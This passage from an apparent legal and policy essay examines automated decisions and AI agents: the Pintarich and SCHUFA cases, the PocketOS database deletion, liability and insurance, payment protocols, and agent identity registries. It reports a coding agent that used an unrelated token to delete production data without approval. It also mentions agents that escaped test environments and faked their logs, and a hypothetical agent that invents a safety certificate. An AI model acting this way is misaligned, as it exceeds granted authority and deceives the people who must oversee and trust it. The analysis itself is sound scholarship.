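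The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases were unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted this, and the growth of automated letters supports his view. His approach is also fairer to the recipient, who has no way of knowing what the officer was thinking beyond what the letter says. Under the majority's rule, an agency may benefit from failing to check its own letters.

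Kerr's approach would not bind the government to every computer error. Australian law sometimes lets an agency treat a legally defective decision as no decision at all and decide again. The tax office chose not to rely on that argument.

The case does not settle what happens when software handles a request from start to finish, because an officer was involved in this one. If a court applied the majority's rule to such software, the rule could hurt someone who had received a benefit, since the agency might say that nobody had decided to grant it. Someone the software had refused might have no decision to challenge. But the rule could help a citizen when an agency needs a valid decision before it can demand money.

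### Reform in Australia

Australian legislators often avoid this problem by writing that a decision made by a computer counts as the decision of a particular person. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026), which drafts federal laws, says this is usually a minister, the head of an agency or the agency itself. Such a clause makes someone answerable and removes the need to find a mental process, but it does not make that person look at the decision. It might not have helped Pintarich either, because he was dealing with an officer who had used a template, not a computer that the law had authorised to decide.

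These clauses do not cover everything. In *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of federal legislation that authorise automated decisions, with different wording and safeguards. The department published the paper in response to an inquiry into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering debts from people who had received welfare payments. The inquiry recommended a consistent legal framework, a clear way to seek review, and a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

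An auditor would be useful because many people do not know that a computer has made an error or how to challenge it. The department acknowledged that Robodebt had shown how much harm an unlawful system can do before complaints and court cases stop it. The "fire alarm" oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz described has this weakness because it works only if somebody complains.

Reform has been slow. In July 2026 the government said that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework for federal agencies' use of automated decisions (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). In September an independent member of parliament introduced a bill that would require agencies to disclose their use of automated decisions and let people override the high-risk ones. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a page promoting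 the bill, says that an algorithm made the final decisions on older Australians' care funding for most of a year, and that the government's later remedy applies only to "clearly incorrect" cases.

### A right that applies because no person was involved

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right applies only when no person makes the decision. A typical example is a bank's automatic refusal of a loan.

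The article allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when the law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to step in.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a computer-generated score for how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

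The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there could have been a gap in the borrower's protection, because the lender would not necessarily know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have no duties under Article 22. The court looked at where the outcome is actually determined, which is also a sensible way to decide whether a process is unattended.

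Pintarich's case shows that someone could still be protected by neither kind of rule. An officer had spoken to him and typed in the figures, which might have been enough human involvement to keep Article 22 from applying. But the officer had not thought enough about the interest to make a decision under Australian law.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but later replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and turned a general ban with exceptions into general permission with safeguards. People can still object, ask for meaningful human intervention and challenge the result. The law firm Wiggin explains that strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

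The change does not necessarily harm the people affected. Many automated decisions are routine, and a quick answer that they can challenge may be better than a slow one from an official. But a company now needs less justification for taking a person out of the decision, and those affected are more responsible for noticing errors themselves.

The British rules also still depend on recognising when no person is meaningfully involved. The UK's data protection regulator examined recruitment software and found that many employers described it as support for human decisions, though often no person was meaningfully involved, according to Inside Privacy. These employers may have had duties to job applicants without realising it. Regulations now require the regulator to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions (Burges Salmon, 2026).

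### Only for the subject of the decision

Article 22 and the British rules protect only individuals, and only from decisions about them. They would not protect a company such as Pulsar Trading Capital, one of the two customers in the Singapore case. The other customer, Yu Tomita, was an individual, and under a rule like Article 22 he might have argued that the platform made an automated decision about him when it bought ether on his account. He could then have asked for a human to review the purchase, but the review would not have settled whether B2C2 could keep the bitcoin.

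People who drink water from an unattended pumping station would have even less to rely on, because software that slows the pump makes no decision about any particular resident, even if it leaves the whole town without water. The residents need rules that apply to the system itself, such as the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight.

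## Who pays when an agent causes loss but no injury

Rules on automated decisions can let someone have an unfair result reviewed, but a business that has lost a day's trade usually wants compensation. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings for car rental firms. Nobody was injured, but when customers arrived to collect their cars the next morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were.

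### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS, posted an account on X the next day. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when it found that some credentials did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

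The agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it could also be used to delete live customer data. The deletion took nine seconds. A person had set the task, but nobody approved the deletion or had a realistic chance to stop it, so the process was in practice unattended.

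The backups on the same volume disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. He alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

Railway kept separate backups at another location for disasters such as a fire. As Leib reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), Crane said that Cooper had restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* mentions a three-month gap, but Railway says the customer has all its data back. The lasting losses were therefore mainly some two days of disruption and many hours of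 staff time.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. He calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model will write a plausible explanation whenever someone asks for one. The token and Railway's records are much more reliable evidence of how the deletion was possible.

### Four companies that might pay

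Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Many people online blamed Crane, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") (Baba Aissa, 2026). Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that the customer had given a token with full permissions. Each company, including the model's maker, could have done something differently.

| Possible payer | What it could have done | Its best defence |
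|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the user | Kept the token out of the agent's reach and a recent backup elsewhere | It had given the agent safety rules and did not know how powerful the token was |
| Cursor, the tool maker | Blocked the command, since it advertised guardrails against destructive actions | The customer's token authorised the command and Railway carried it out |
| Anthropic, the model developer | Trained the model to check before deleting anything | It did not choose the tools, the token or the approval settings |
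| Railway, the cloud host | Asked for confirmation or delayed the deletion | The request carried a valid token, and Railway recovered the data |

The defences for Cursor and Anthropic are guesses, because neither had commented publicly when The Deep Dive wrote its report.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, but in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab describes narrower tokens that PocketOS could have used. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make this choice obvious. A court might reasonably find both companies at fault.

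Railway's position is weaker on the deletion itself. A person who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, while a program that sent the same instruction directly had none. Railway has since added the delay for programs. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reads Railway's post as admitting some culpability. American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of negligence, because doing so could discourage companies from making repairs. But the website's delay existed before the accident, which suggests Railway already knew how to prevent this kind of loss.

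The rental firms had contracts with PocketOS and could sue it for failing to provide the service. Software contracts often exclude lost profits and cap damages at the fees for a certain period. A hypothetical firm that paid $300 a month, with a cap of one year's fees, could recover at most $3,600 even if it lost $20,000. The rental firms had no contract with Railway, Cursor or Anthropic over the booking system, so they would need another legal basis to sue those companies, usually negligence.

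### Why an injury would make the claim easier

Negligence law in many places protects people's bodies and property much better than their income. In *Spartan Steel v Martin*, an English case from 1972, contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory while digging up a road. The court awarded the factory £368 for the batch of metal that the power cut spoiled and £400 for the lost profit on that batch. It refused another £1,767 for four batches that the factory could not process until the power came back, because the same carelessness had not damaged them.

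Judges worry that one mistake could lead to endless claims if people could recover purely financial losses. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". California's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in 2019, after a long leak from an underground gas storage facility at Aliso Canyon drove thousands of people from their homes. The court held that local businesses could not recover income from lost customers in negligence, because the leak had not injured anyone in the business or damaged its property.

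The rule has exceptions, such as when a professional takes on responsibility for a client's finances, and some countries, including France, have no such general rule. Where it applies, a rental firm that lost Saturday's customers would probably have no negligence claim against Railway, however careless Railway had been. The firm could argue that the deletion damaged its property, but courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property. If the agent had been running a lift at the depot and dropped one car onto another, the cars' owners could have sued the agent's supplier even without a contract.

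Losses from dealings between two companies' agents raise the same difficulty. Suppose a flour mill's sales agent misreads a message from a bakery chain's buying agent and cancels a week of deliveries. The chain's bakeries close for two days and lose $80,000. The chain can sue the mill under their contract, subject to any cap on liability, but would struggle to sue the company that built the mill's agent. Cafés that ran out of the chain's bread would struggle to sue anyone except the chain. Shops that lost a day's trade because the invented pumping station failed would be in much the same position.

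### Europe's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that a defect in the product caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.

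These rules would greatly help someone injured by an AI system, but they exclude most losses like those at PocketOS. Only natural persons can claim, so companies cannot. The directive does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, or any data the owner uses for work, even if the owner also uses it privately. It also does not cover purely financial loss.

| Who suffers the loss | Claim under the directive |
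|---|---|
| PocketOS, a rental company or the bakery chain | No, because companies cannot claim |
| A self-employed person who rents out three cars and loses the booking records | No, because the data is for work |
| A tourist who finds that no car is waiting | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A student whose personal files a coding agent deletes | Probably, if a defect in the agent caused the deletion |

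The student example is plausible. Crane mentions a Cursor user who reported losing a dissertation and personal data after asking the tool to find duplicate articles. The directive could help someone in the EU who suffers a similar loss from a product released after the deadline.

Legislators had a reasonable argument for these limits, since companies can usually protect themselves through contracts and insurance. The argument is less convincing for a rental firm with a dozen cars, which cannot negotiate terms with a cloud host it may never have heard of. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but has withdrawn it, as AIhub notes. The directive would still have left national limits on financial loss in place.

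### When an authorised agent buys the wrong thing

Consumers who let an agent spend their money may also be able to get compensation from their bank. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a hotel in Portland for up to $300, meaning Portland, Oregon, and the agent books a non-refundable room in Portland, Maine, for $280. No one stole the traveller's money, the hotel has a room ready, and the agent stayed within its spending limit.

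US law limits what consumers lose when money leaves their bank account without their permission. Someone who promptly reports a stolen debit card generally loses no more than $50. But a payment counts as authorised if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it. The official commentary gives the example of a relative or colleague who spends more than the consumer allowed. The consumer bears the whole loss until they tell the bank that this person no longer has permission.

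An AI agent is not a person, so the comparison is inexact. Still, the bank could argue that the traveller either made the payment through software or handed over access to the account. Under either argument, the traveller pays. The rules for credit cards are similar, although liability also depends on whether the spender appeared to have the cardholder's authority.

Under British and EU rules, who bears the loss depends on whether the customer consented to the payment in the way agreed with the bank. If the traveller had agreed that the agent could charge the card, the bank would probably treat the payment as authorised. The rules allow a refund for some card payments if the customer did not approve an exact amount and the bill was higher than they could reasonably have expected. This might help with an open-ended booking that came to $2,000, but not with a normally priced room in the wrong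 city.

| What goes wrong | United States | Britain and the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the card details from the agent | The bank refunds most or all of the loss | The same |
| The agent spends more than the customer allowed | The customer probably pays | Depends on whether the limit was part of the consent given to the bank |
| The agent keeps to the limit but picks the wrong city | The customer pays | The customer pays, unless the hotel agrees to cancel |
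| The hotel has no room | The customer can dispute a card payment | The same |

Consumers in Britain and the EU can also cancel most online purchases within 14 days. That solves much of the problem if an agent orders the wrong shoes, but the right does not cover hotel rooms for set dates. The bakery would have less protection if its buying agent made a mistake, because the American rules on electronic transfers cover only consumers' accounts and only consumers have the right to cancel.

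Payment schemes for agents mainly offer better evidence for disputes. When Visa launched Intelligent Commerce in April 2025, it promised that customers could set spending limits and that data about each purchase would help it manage disputes. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced the same week, gives agents their own payment tokens so that banks can recognise their purchases. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which followed in September, provides a signed record of what the customer authorised.

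Such a record would help a customer whose agent had ignored a $300 limit. In the Portland case, it would probably help the hotel instead, by proving that the booking matched the instructions. To cover losses like that one, a network or agent company would have to promise refunds when an agent follows the instructions but chooses badly. It would also have to limit those refunds so that customers did not use them to cancel bookings they merely regretted.

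### What regulators have settled

British regulators have repeatedly told companies that they remain responsible for their agents. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers. The guidance also tells businesses to have a person actively check the agent's decisions, which would be hard for a company running an unattended process.

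The UK's data protection regulator took a similar position on 8 October, when its director of technology regulation said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that the regulator has also asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about their tests of agents, but has not found any of them in breach.

On 30 October, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator Ofcom published a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), from the forum the two regulators share, introduces the statement. On 16 November, they sent ministers a letter, published by DRCF (2026), setting out what they expect of companies that launch agents. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that companies had not been "consistently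 early or open" in approaching them.

A week later the FCA published its own expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that technology companies could come under financial regulation if their agents arrange loans, payments or investments for consumers. This could matter to the traveller in Portland, because customers of regulated financial firms can generally complain to a free ombudsman, who may order compensation without a court case.

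In the United States, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said on 25 September that he would resist talk of AI tools as if they were people. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes his argument that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" This argument does not quite fit PocketOS, because nobody told the agent to delete anything and its written rules forbade it. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, explains such cases better. The agent broke its instructions but stayed within the access that people had given it. Brinsa also notes that Ferguson's remarks are not law.

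These statements make it hard for a company to defend itself to its customers by blaming the agent. PocketOS could not reasonably use that defence against the rental firms, although the regulators mainly protect consumers and the rental firms are businesses. The statements also do not establish how PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway should share the cost.

The liability of model developers is the least certain. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that important gaps in liability remain, especially for developers. In 2024, as an ordinary commissioner, Ferguson opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. In his view, the maker of a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. Anthropic would have a strong defence under that test, since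 nobody at PocketOS meant any harm.

The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which agents got out of their test environments, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. The result may not settle the question about PocketOS, because the developers were running the agents themselves in those tests.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

Liability is supposed to prevent harm as well as compensate for it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained when the threat of a lawsuit makes people careful enough and when the state should set safety rules in advance. Lawsuits have an advantage when companies understand their own risks better than regulators do, and they cost little until something goes wrong. They work badly when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when its victims are unlikely to sue.

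A simple formula shows the effect. Let *p* be the yearly chance of an accident, *L* the loss it would cause, *W* the wealth of the company responsible and *q* the chance that the victims trace the loss and sue successfully. A safeguard that prevents the accident is worth its cost to society if it costs less than

p × L

a year. But a company that thinks only about lawsuits will pay for it only if it costs less than

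p × q × (*L* or *W*, whichever is smaller).

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of destroying $5 million of other companies' business. The company running it is worth $500,000, and the victims would sue successfully half the time. The expected harm is $50,000 a year, so a $10,000 safeguard is well worth having. But the company expects to pay only $2,500 a year in damages, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. If the victims always sued successfully, it would still expect to pay only $5,000. If they succeeded half the time but the company could pay in full, it would expect to pay $25,000, which is more than the safeguard costs.

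The loss at PocketOS was easy to trace because the whole database vanished and the founder wrote about it publicly. Suing would have been less attractive, since each rental firm may have lost only a few busy days of business and a lawsuit against a software company could easily cost more than that. Losses between agents will often be harder to trace. If a buying agent overpays by 2% on thousands of small orders, people may never look for a culprit. A generous compensation rule does little in such cases unless the companies also keep good records and check them.

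### Ways to divide the bill

Suppose the rental firms together lost $200,000 and the law let them claim it. Under a fault rule, they would have to prove that one of the four companies had been careless. The rule puts pressure on companies to fix obvious weaknesses, such as the missing delay at Railway. But much of the evidence is in the companies' own records, and each company can blame the others. If an agent caused the loss even though everyone took reasonable care, the rental firms would get nothing.

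Strict liability for the deployer, the company that puts the agent to work, is simpler. PocketOS would pay the $200,000 even if it had done nothing wrong, and could try to recover some of it from its suppliers. The rental firms would know whom to sue, and PocketOS would have a strong reason to choose its tools carefully and limit their access. But if PocketOS had only $50,000, the firms would still be $150,000 short. PocketOS also had no power to change how Railway handled deletions.

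A third possibility is to share liability along the supply chain. In one hypothetical split, a court would assign 40% to Railway, 30% to PocketOS, 20% to Cursor and 10% to Anthropic.

| Rule | PocketOS can pay $50,000 | What the rental firms receive |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS alone is liable | It pays all it has | $50,000 |
| Each company pays only its own share | It falls $10,000 short of its $60,000 share | $190,000 |
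| Each company is liable for the whole sum | The other three cover the shortfall | $200,000 |

The last rule is best for victims, but it could leave the richest company with most of the bill for others' mistakes. A model developer that could owe $200,000 for a 10% share might refuse to serve small customers. The European think tank interface argues that responsibility should move towards developers as agents gain autonomy and users lose control. It compares this with Britain's law on automated vehicles, which shifts liability away from the person in the car.

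That argument has some force in the PocketOS case, where the agent deleted the volume without being asked. But the cheapest reliable fix was at Railway. A 48-hour delay works whichever model a customer uses, while better training only makes a bad decision less likely. Liability should fall on whoever had the power to prevent the loss, and that is not always the builder of the most autonomous component.

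### Insurance, funds and bonds

None of these rules helps if the company responsible has no money. Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI* describes a proposal to make those who deploy certain high-risk AI systems buy insurance or pay into a pooled compensation fund. It presents this as better than making an AI system a legal person that could be sued, which might let the people behind the system escape liability too easily. An agent with legal personality but no assets would also be unable to pay compensation.

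Compulsory insurance helps cover losses that a company couldn't afford to pay for itself. An insurer that might have to pay $5 million will set its premiums accordingly, and can charge less to companies that keep separate backups and restrict their agents' access. A fund can also pay for harm that nobody can trace to a responsible party. In Britain, for example, motor insurers finance compensation for victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers.

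But the law can require insurance only if somebody is willing to sell it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Verisk's standard business liability policy already excluded most claims for lost electronic data, so a company in PocketOS's position would probably need separate technology or cyber cover anyway. Specialist insurers have begun to sell policies for AI failures, but they will find them hard to price with few past claims to study.

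A posted bond avoids some of this difficulty because it caps what anyone will have to pay. California requires companies with driverless cars to show they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. American freight brokers, who arrange transport without owning the lorries, must have $75,000 available for unpaid hauliers and customers. A business agent that signs contracts all day is more like the broker than the car, and a bond linked to its spending limit would be easy to calculate. If the agent could commit $100,000 before someone had to renew its permission, a bond of that size would cover the money it spent, but not the wider harm from a deleted database or a closed bakery.

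### Would strict liability discourage useful agents?

Companies that use agents could fairly complain that strict liability would make them pay for more of an agent's mistakes than an employee's. An employer generally pays for an employee's mistake only if the employee was careless. Suppose a firm's staff cause ten losses a year of $10,000 each, four of them through carelessness, so the firm pays $40,000. If an agent doing the same work caused six such losses, the firm would pay $60,000 under strict liability, so it would have a reason to keep the staff even though they cause more harm.

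One answer is to make the firm pay whenever it would have been careless for a person to do what the agent did. This fits the CMA's comparison with employees, and it would probably have covered the PocketOS case, since a competent engineer would not guess which database a command would delete. But an agent can cause losses unlike any that a person would cause, so courts would have little to compare them with.

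Legislators could therefore reserve strict liability for actions that cannot be undone and that affect many outsiders at once, such as deleting the records of hundreds of businesses. A company could avoid much of this liability by making those actions reversible. If Railway had applied its 48-hour delay to deletions by programs in April, Crane could have restored the database himself on Friday afternoon, and the rental firms would have had their bookings on Saturday.

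## Identifying agents and deciding which authority is in charge

When two software agents trade across borders, people who lose money may not know who operates the other agent or which country's authorities can help. The rental firms that lost their bookings at least knew which companies were involved.

Suppose a furniture shop in Lisbon uses a buying agent that runs on servers in Ireland. The agent orders 50 chairs from a Vietnamese factory's sales agent, which runs in Singapore, and pays €4,000 through an American card network. The sales agent has invented the chairs' fire-safety certificate. Nobody at the shop or the factory reads the exchange, and the chairs have not been involved in a fire so far.

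Five countries have some connection with this sale, and the authorities in each could reasonably leave it to the others. A country can often apply its law to events abroad, but its officers generally cannot search an office or seize a computer there without the other country's consent. Portuguese regulators could therefore find that the factory broke product-safety rules and still be unable to stop its sales agent.

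### Four ways to assign authority

| Basis | Who would act | What it catches | What it misses | How people might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the principal is (the person or organisation an agent acts for) | Vietnam, for the factory | Companies with money, staff or a licence to lose | Agents whose owner nobody can identify | Set up a company in a lenient country |
| Where the computing runs | Singapore, for the sales agent | Servers and records | Owners and victims elsewhere | Move the software |
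| Where the effects are felt | Portugal | Harm to local people, whoever caused it | Companies with nothing there to seize | Spread small losses over many countries |
| Which gateway the action passed | The United States | Any agent that needs the payment network | Harm that involves no payment | Pay another way |

If authority over an agent depended on where its owner registered it, a country could attract owners by charging low fees and making few checks. This has happened in shipping, where Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register a large share of the world's merchant ships, although few of the owners are based there.

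The location of a server is an even weaker guide, because a company can move software abroad in minutes. Under the UN's 2005 convention on electronic contracts, a place does not become a company's place of business merely because the company has equipment there. US law treats evidence similarly. After Microsoft resisted a warrant for e-mails stored in Ireland, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it.

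The reach of the EU's AI Act depends partly on where an AI system has effects. The Act covers companies outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU. This protects people where the harm occurs, but an agent that sells worldwide may face dozens of sets of rules. Fraud can also escape attention when the losses are spread across many countries. If a sales agent cheats 10,000 buyers in 40 countries of €50 each, it takes €500,000 in total but an average of only €12,500 per country, which may be too little for any one authority to pursue.

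A country that controls a gateway can enforce its rules far beyond its borders. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for moving dollars through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Other countries may object to this power because it lets the country that controls the gateway impose its own policies on deals between foreigners.

These bases work best together. Portugal has the best reason to lead the chair investigation because the chairs are there. It could ask Singapore to preserve the sales agent's records, the card network to hold further payments, and Vietnam to deal with the factory. Someone still has to connect the sales agent to the factory, which requires some form of identity.

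### A credential, a mandate and a log

An agent can prove whom it acts for (its principal) much as a website proves its address. Its operator creates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The agent signs its messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. A bank, registry or other issuer checks the principal's identity and signs a certificate that links the principal to the public key. A seller who trusts the issuer then knows whose agent sent an order, but not whether the agent is reliable.

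The agent also needs a mandate, a signed statement of what it may do, such as buying chairs for up to €4,500 before Friday. The principal should sign the mandate with a key the agent cannot use, because otherwise the agent could sign its own.

Finally, an investigator needs a log. One way to reveal tampering is to give each entry a fingerprint, *h*, calculated from its contents and the previous fingerprint:

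hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes an old order, every later fingerprint stops matching. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so an outsider should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint. The agent should not be able to edit the log, since agents in the Hugging Face intrusion faked parts of theirs.

### Buying the chairs

Google's Agent Payments Protocol combines some of these elements. If the Lisbon shop used its procedure for purchases with no person present, the sale would go roughly like this:

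1. The owner tells the buying agent what the shop needs. The agent writes an intent mandate for up to 50 chairs with a fire-safety certificate, at no more than €90 each, before Friday. The owner signs it.
2. The agent looks for sellers and presents the mandate to the factory's sales agent.
3. The factory's system offers 50 chairs at €80 each and signs this offer, called a cart.
4. The buying agent checks the cart against the mandate. If the factory's system finds the mandate unclear, it can ask for the owner's confirmation.
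5. The agent obtains a means of payment from the shop's digital wallet. The bank and card network receive a payment mandate, which shows that an agent is buying and that no person is present.
6. The bank approves or refuses the €4,000 charge, and the factory's payment processor confirms the result.

The owner takes part only in the first step, unless the factory asks for confirmation. Afterwards, an investigator could look in several places.

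| Record | Who would have it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate | The shop or its agent's supplier | The owner required a certificate and allowed up to €4,500 |
| Signed cart | Both companies | The factory offered these chairs at this price |
| Payment records | The banks and card network | When the agent paid, and whose account received the money |
| Messages between the agents | Each company or its AI supplier, if they kept them | Where the false certificate first appeared |

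*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) sets out the information a market needs once an agent can pay, including who authorised the payment, what limits applied, which counterparty the agent chose and whether the service arrived. The payment protocol helps most with authority and limits. It does not check whether a certificate is genuine. If the sales agent mentioned the certificate only in a message that its supplier has since deleted, the shop may struggle to prove the lie. The payment trail would still lead to the factory, because a bank has to check who its customers are.

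An agent can avoid that check by paying from a cryptocurrency wallet. With Coinbase's x402 protocol, a website answers an agent's request with a price, the agent signs a payment in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency), and the website delivers what the agent asked for. The blockchain records the amount, the time and the two wallet addresses, but the payment need not include a name or a mandate. Gong points out that software can use such wallets without the identity checks that a bank requires. This makes small purchases of data quick and cheap, but it removes the link that a gateway-based investigation relies on.

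### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore launched a framework for AI agents at Davos on 22 January 2026. It is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, according to the digital ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The framework asks these organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, make people accountable, add technical controls and inform users.

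IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives detailed advice on identity. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, issued this version in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework recommends that organisations give each agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, and keep a central list of agents and their permissions. They should also record whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular user. Permissions should normally expire, and users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

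The framework lets an organisation tie an agent's identity to a user, a department or a supervising agent. Tying it to a supervising agent is adequate only if the chain of supervision eventually reaches a person or company, because nobody can fine an agent.

IMDA also recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as payments. That would bring the Lisbon owner back into the chair sale at step 5. But IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch large numbers of agents, and suggests letting users set an amount above which a purchase needs approval. Dayos, a software firm described in the framework, lets its agent handle 60% of internal IT requests without an engineer. These are reversible tasks such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. The agent needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and may not handle the riskiest 10%.

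No agency enforces Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI itself. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework applies to organisations that deploy agents in Singapore, but it is unclear whether a Vietnamese factory does so just by renting a server there.

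### Guidance from six security agencies

On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), the full text of the guidance, is for governments, infrastructure operators and companies that build, sell or run agents.

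The agencies want developers to give each agent its own keys or certificates. An organisation should keep a trusted registry that links each agent to an approved role, regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any unlisted agent or key. Agents should not be able to alter the logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now.

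This is stricter than Singapore's advice in one useful way, because an unlisted agent gets no access. An organisation's own computers can enforce that rule without an inspector. But the guidance is only a recommendation, so no agency will penalise a company for ignoring it. The registry is also internal. The Lisbon shop could use one to stop an unknown agent from spending its money, but the shop would learn nothing from its registry about the factory's agent unless the two companies agreed to recognise each other's credentials.

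### A registry that checks every action

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in November, proposes a much more ambitious system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It would put every agent that does anything consequential on a registry, along with the data it uses. Eventually each country would run or accredit a registry for agents whose responsible person is domiciled there, so the chair factory would register its agent in Vietnam even though the software runs in Singapore.

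The factory would then write a mandate in ordinary language and code. Before each action the mandate covers, software attached to the agent would check the action against the mandate, any contract with the other side and, where the mandate refers to it, current law. The software could allow the action, deny it, pass it to a person, or forward it to a control layer that holds the agent's current legal records. The shop's software would also check the sales agent's authority. Afterwards, the system would compare signed records from both sides and note any mismatch against both companies.

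If the sales agent created another agent to handle deliveries, the new agent would need its own registry entry and could have no more authority than the sales agent. If the factory cancelled the sales agent's authority, the delivery agent would lose its authority too.

In a sample check from Blycha and colleagues, an agent has permission to negotiate and buy data licences worth up to 50,000 Australian dollars until the end of 2026, and it asks to spend 12,000. The other side's software confirms the registration, the mandate and the limits, and allows the purchase two seconds after the request. The sample does not show whether the limit covers one purchase or all of them. If it covered only one, the agent could make five such purchases and spend 60,000 dollars. Stock exchanges use running totals to solve the same problem with split orders.

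The plan has two means of enforcement. The attached software is supposed to block forbidden actions, and other participants are supposed to refuse unregistered agents. Companies could choose to refuse such agents on their own, but a general duty to register would need legislation, and no country has adopted the plan. Its supporters are testing it in simulations on a supercomputer and have not yet published results. Two companies have filed patent applications on the architecture, and one of them, Nooriam, also maintains its open protocols. A government that made the system compulsory would have to ensure that private companies could not charge others for using it.

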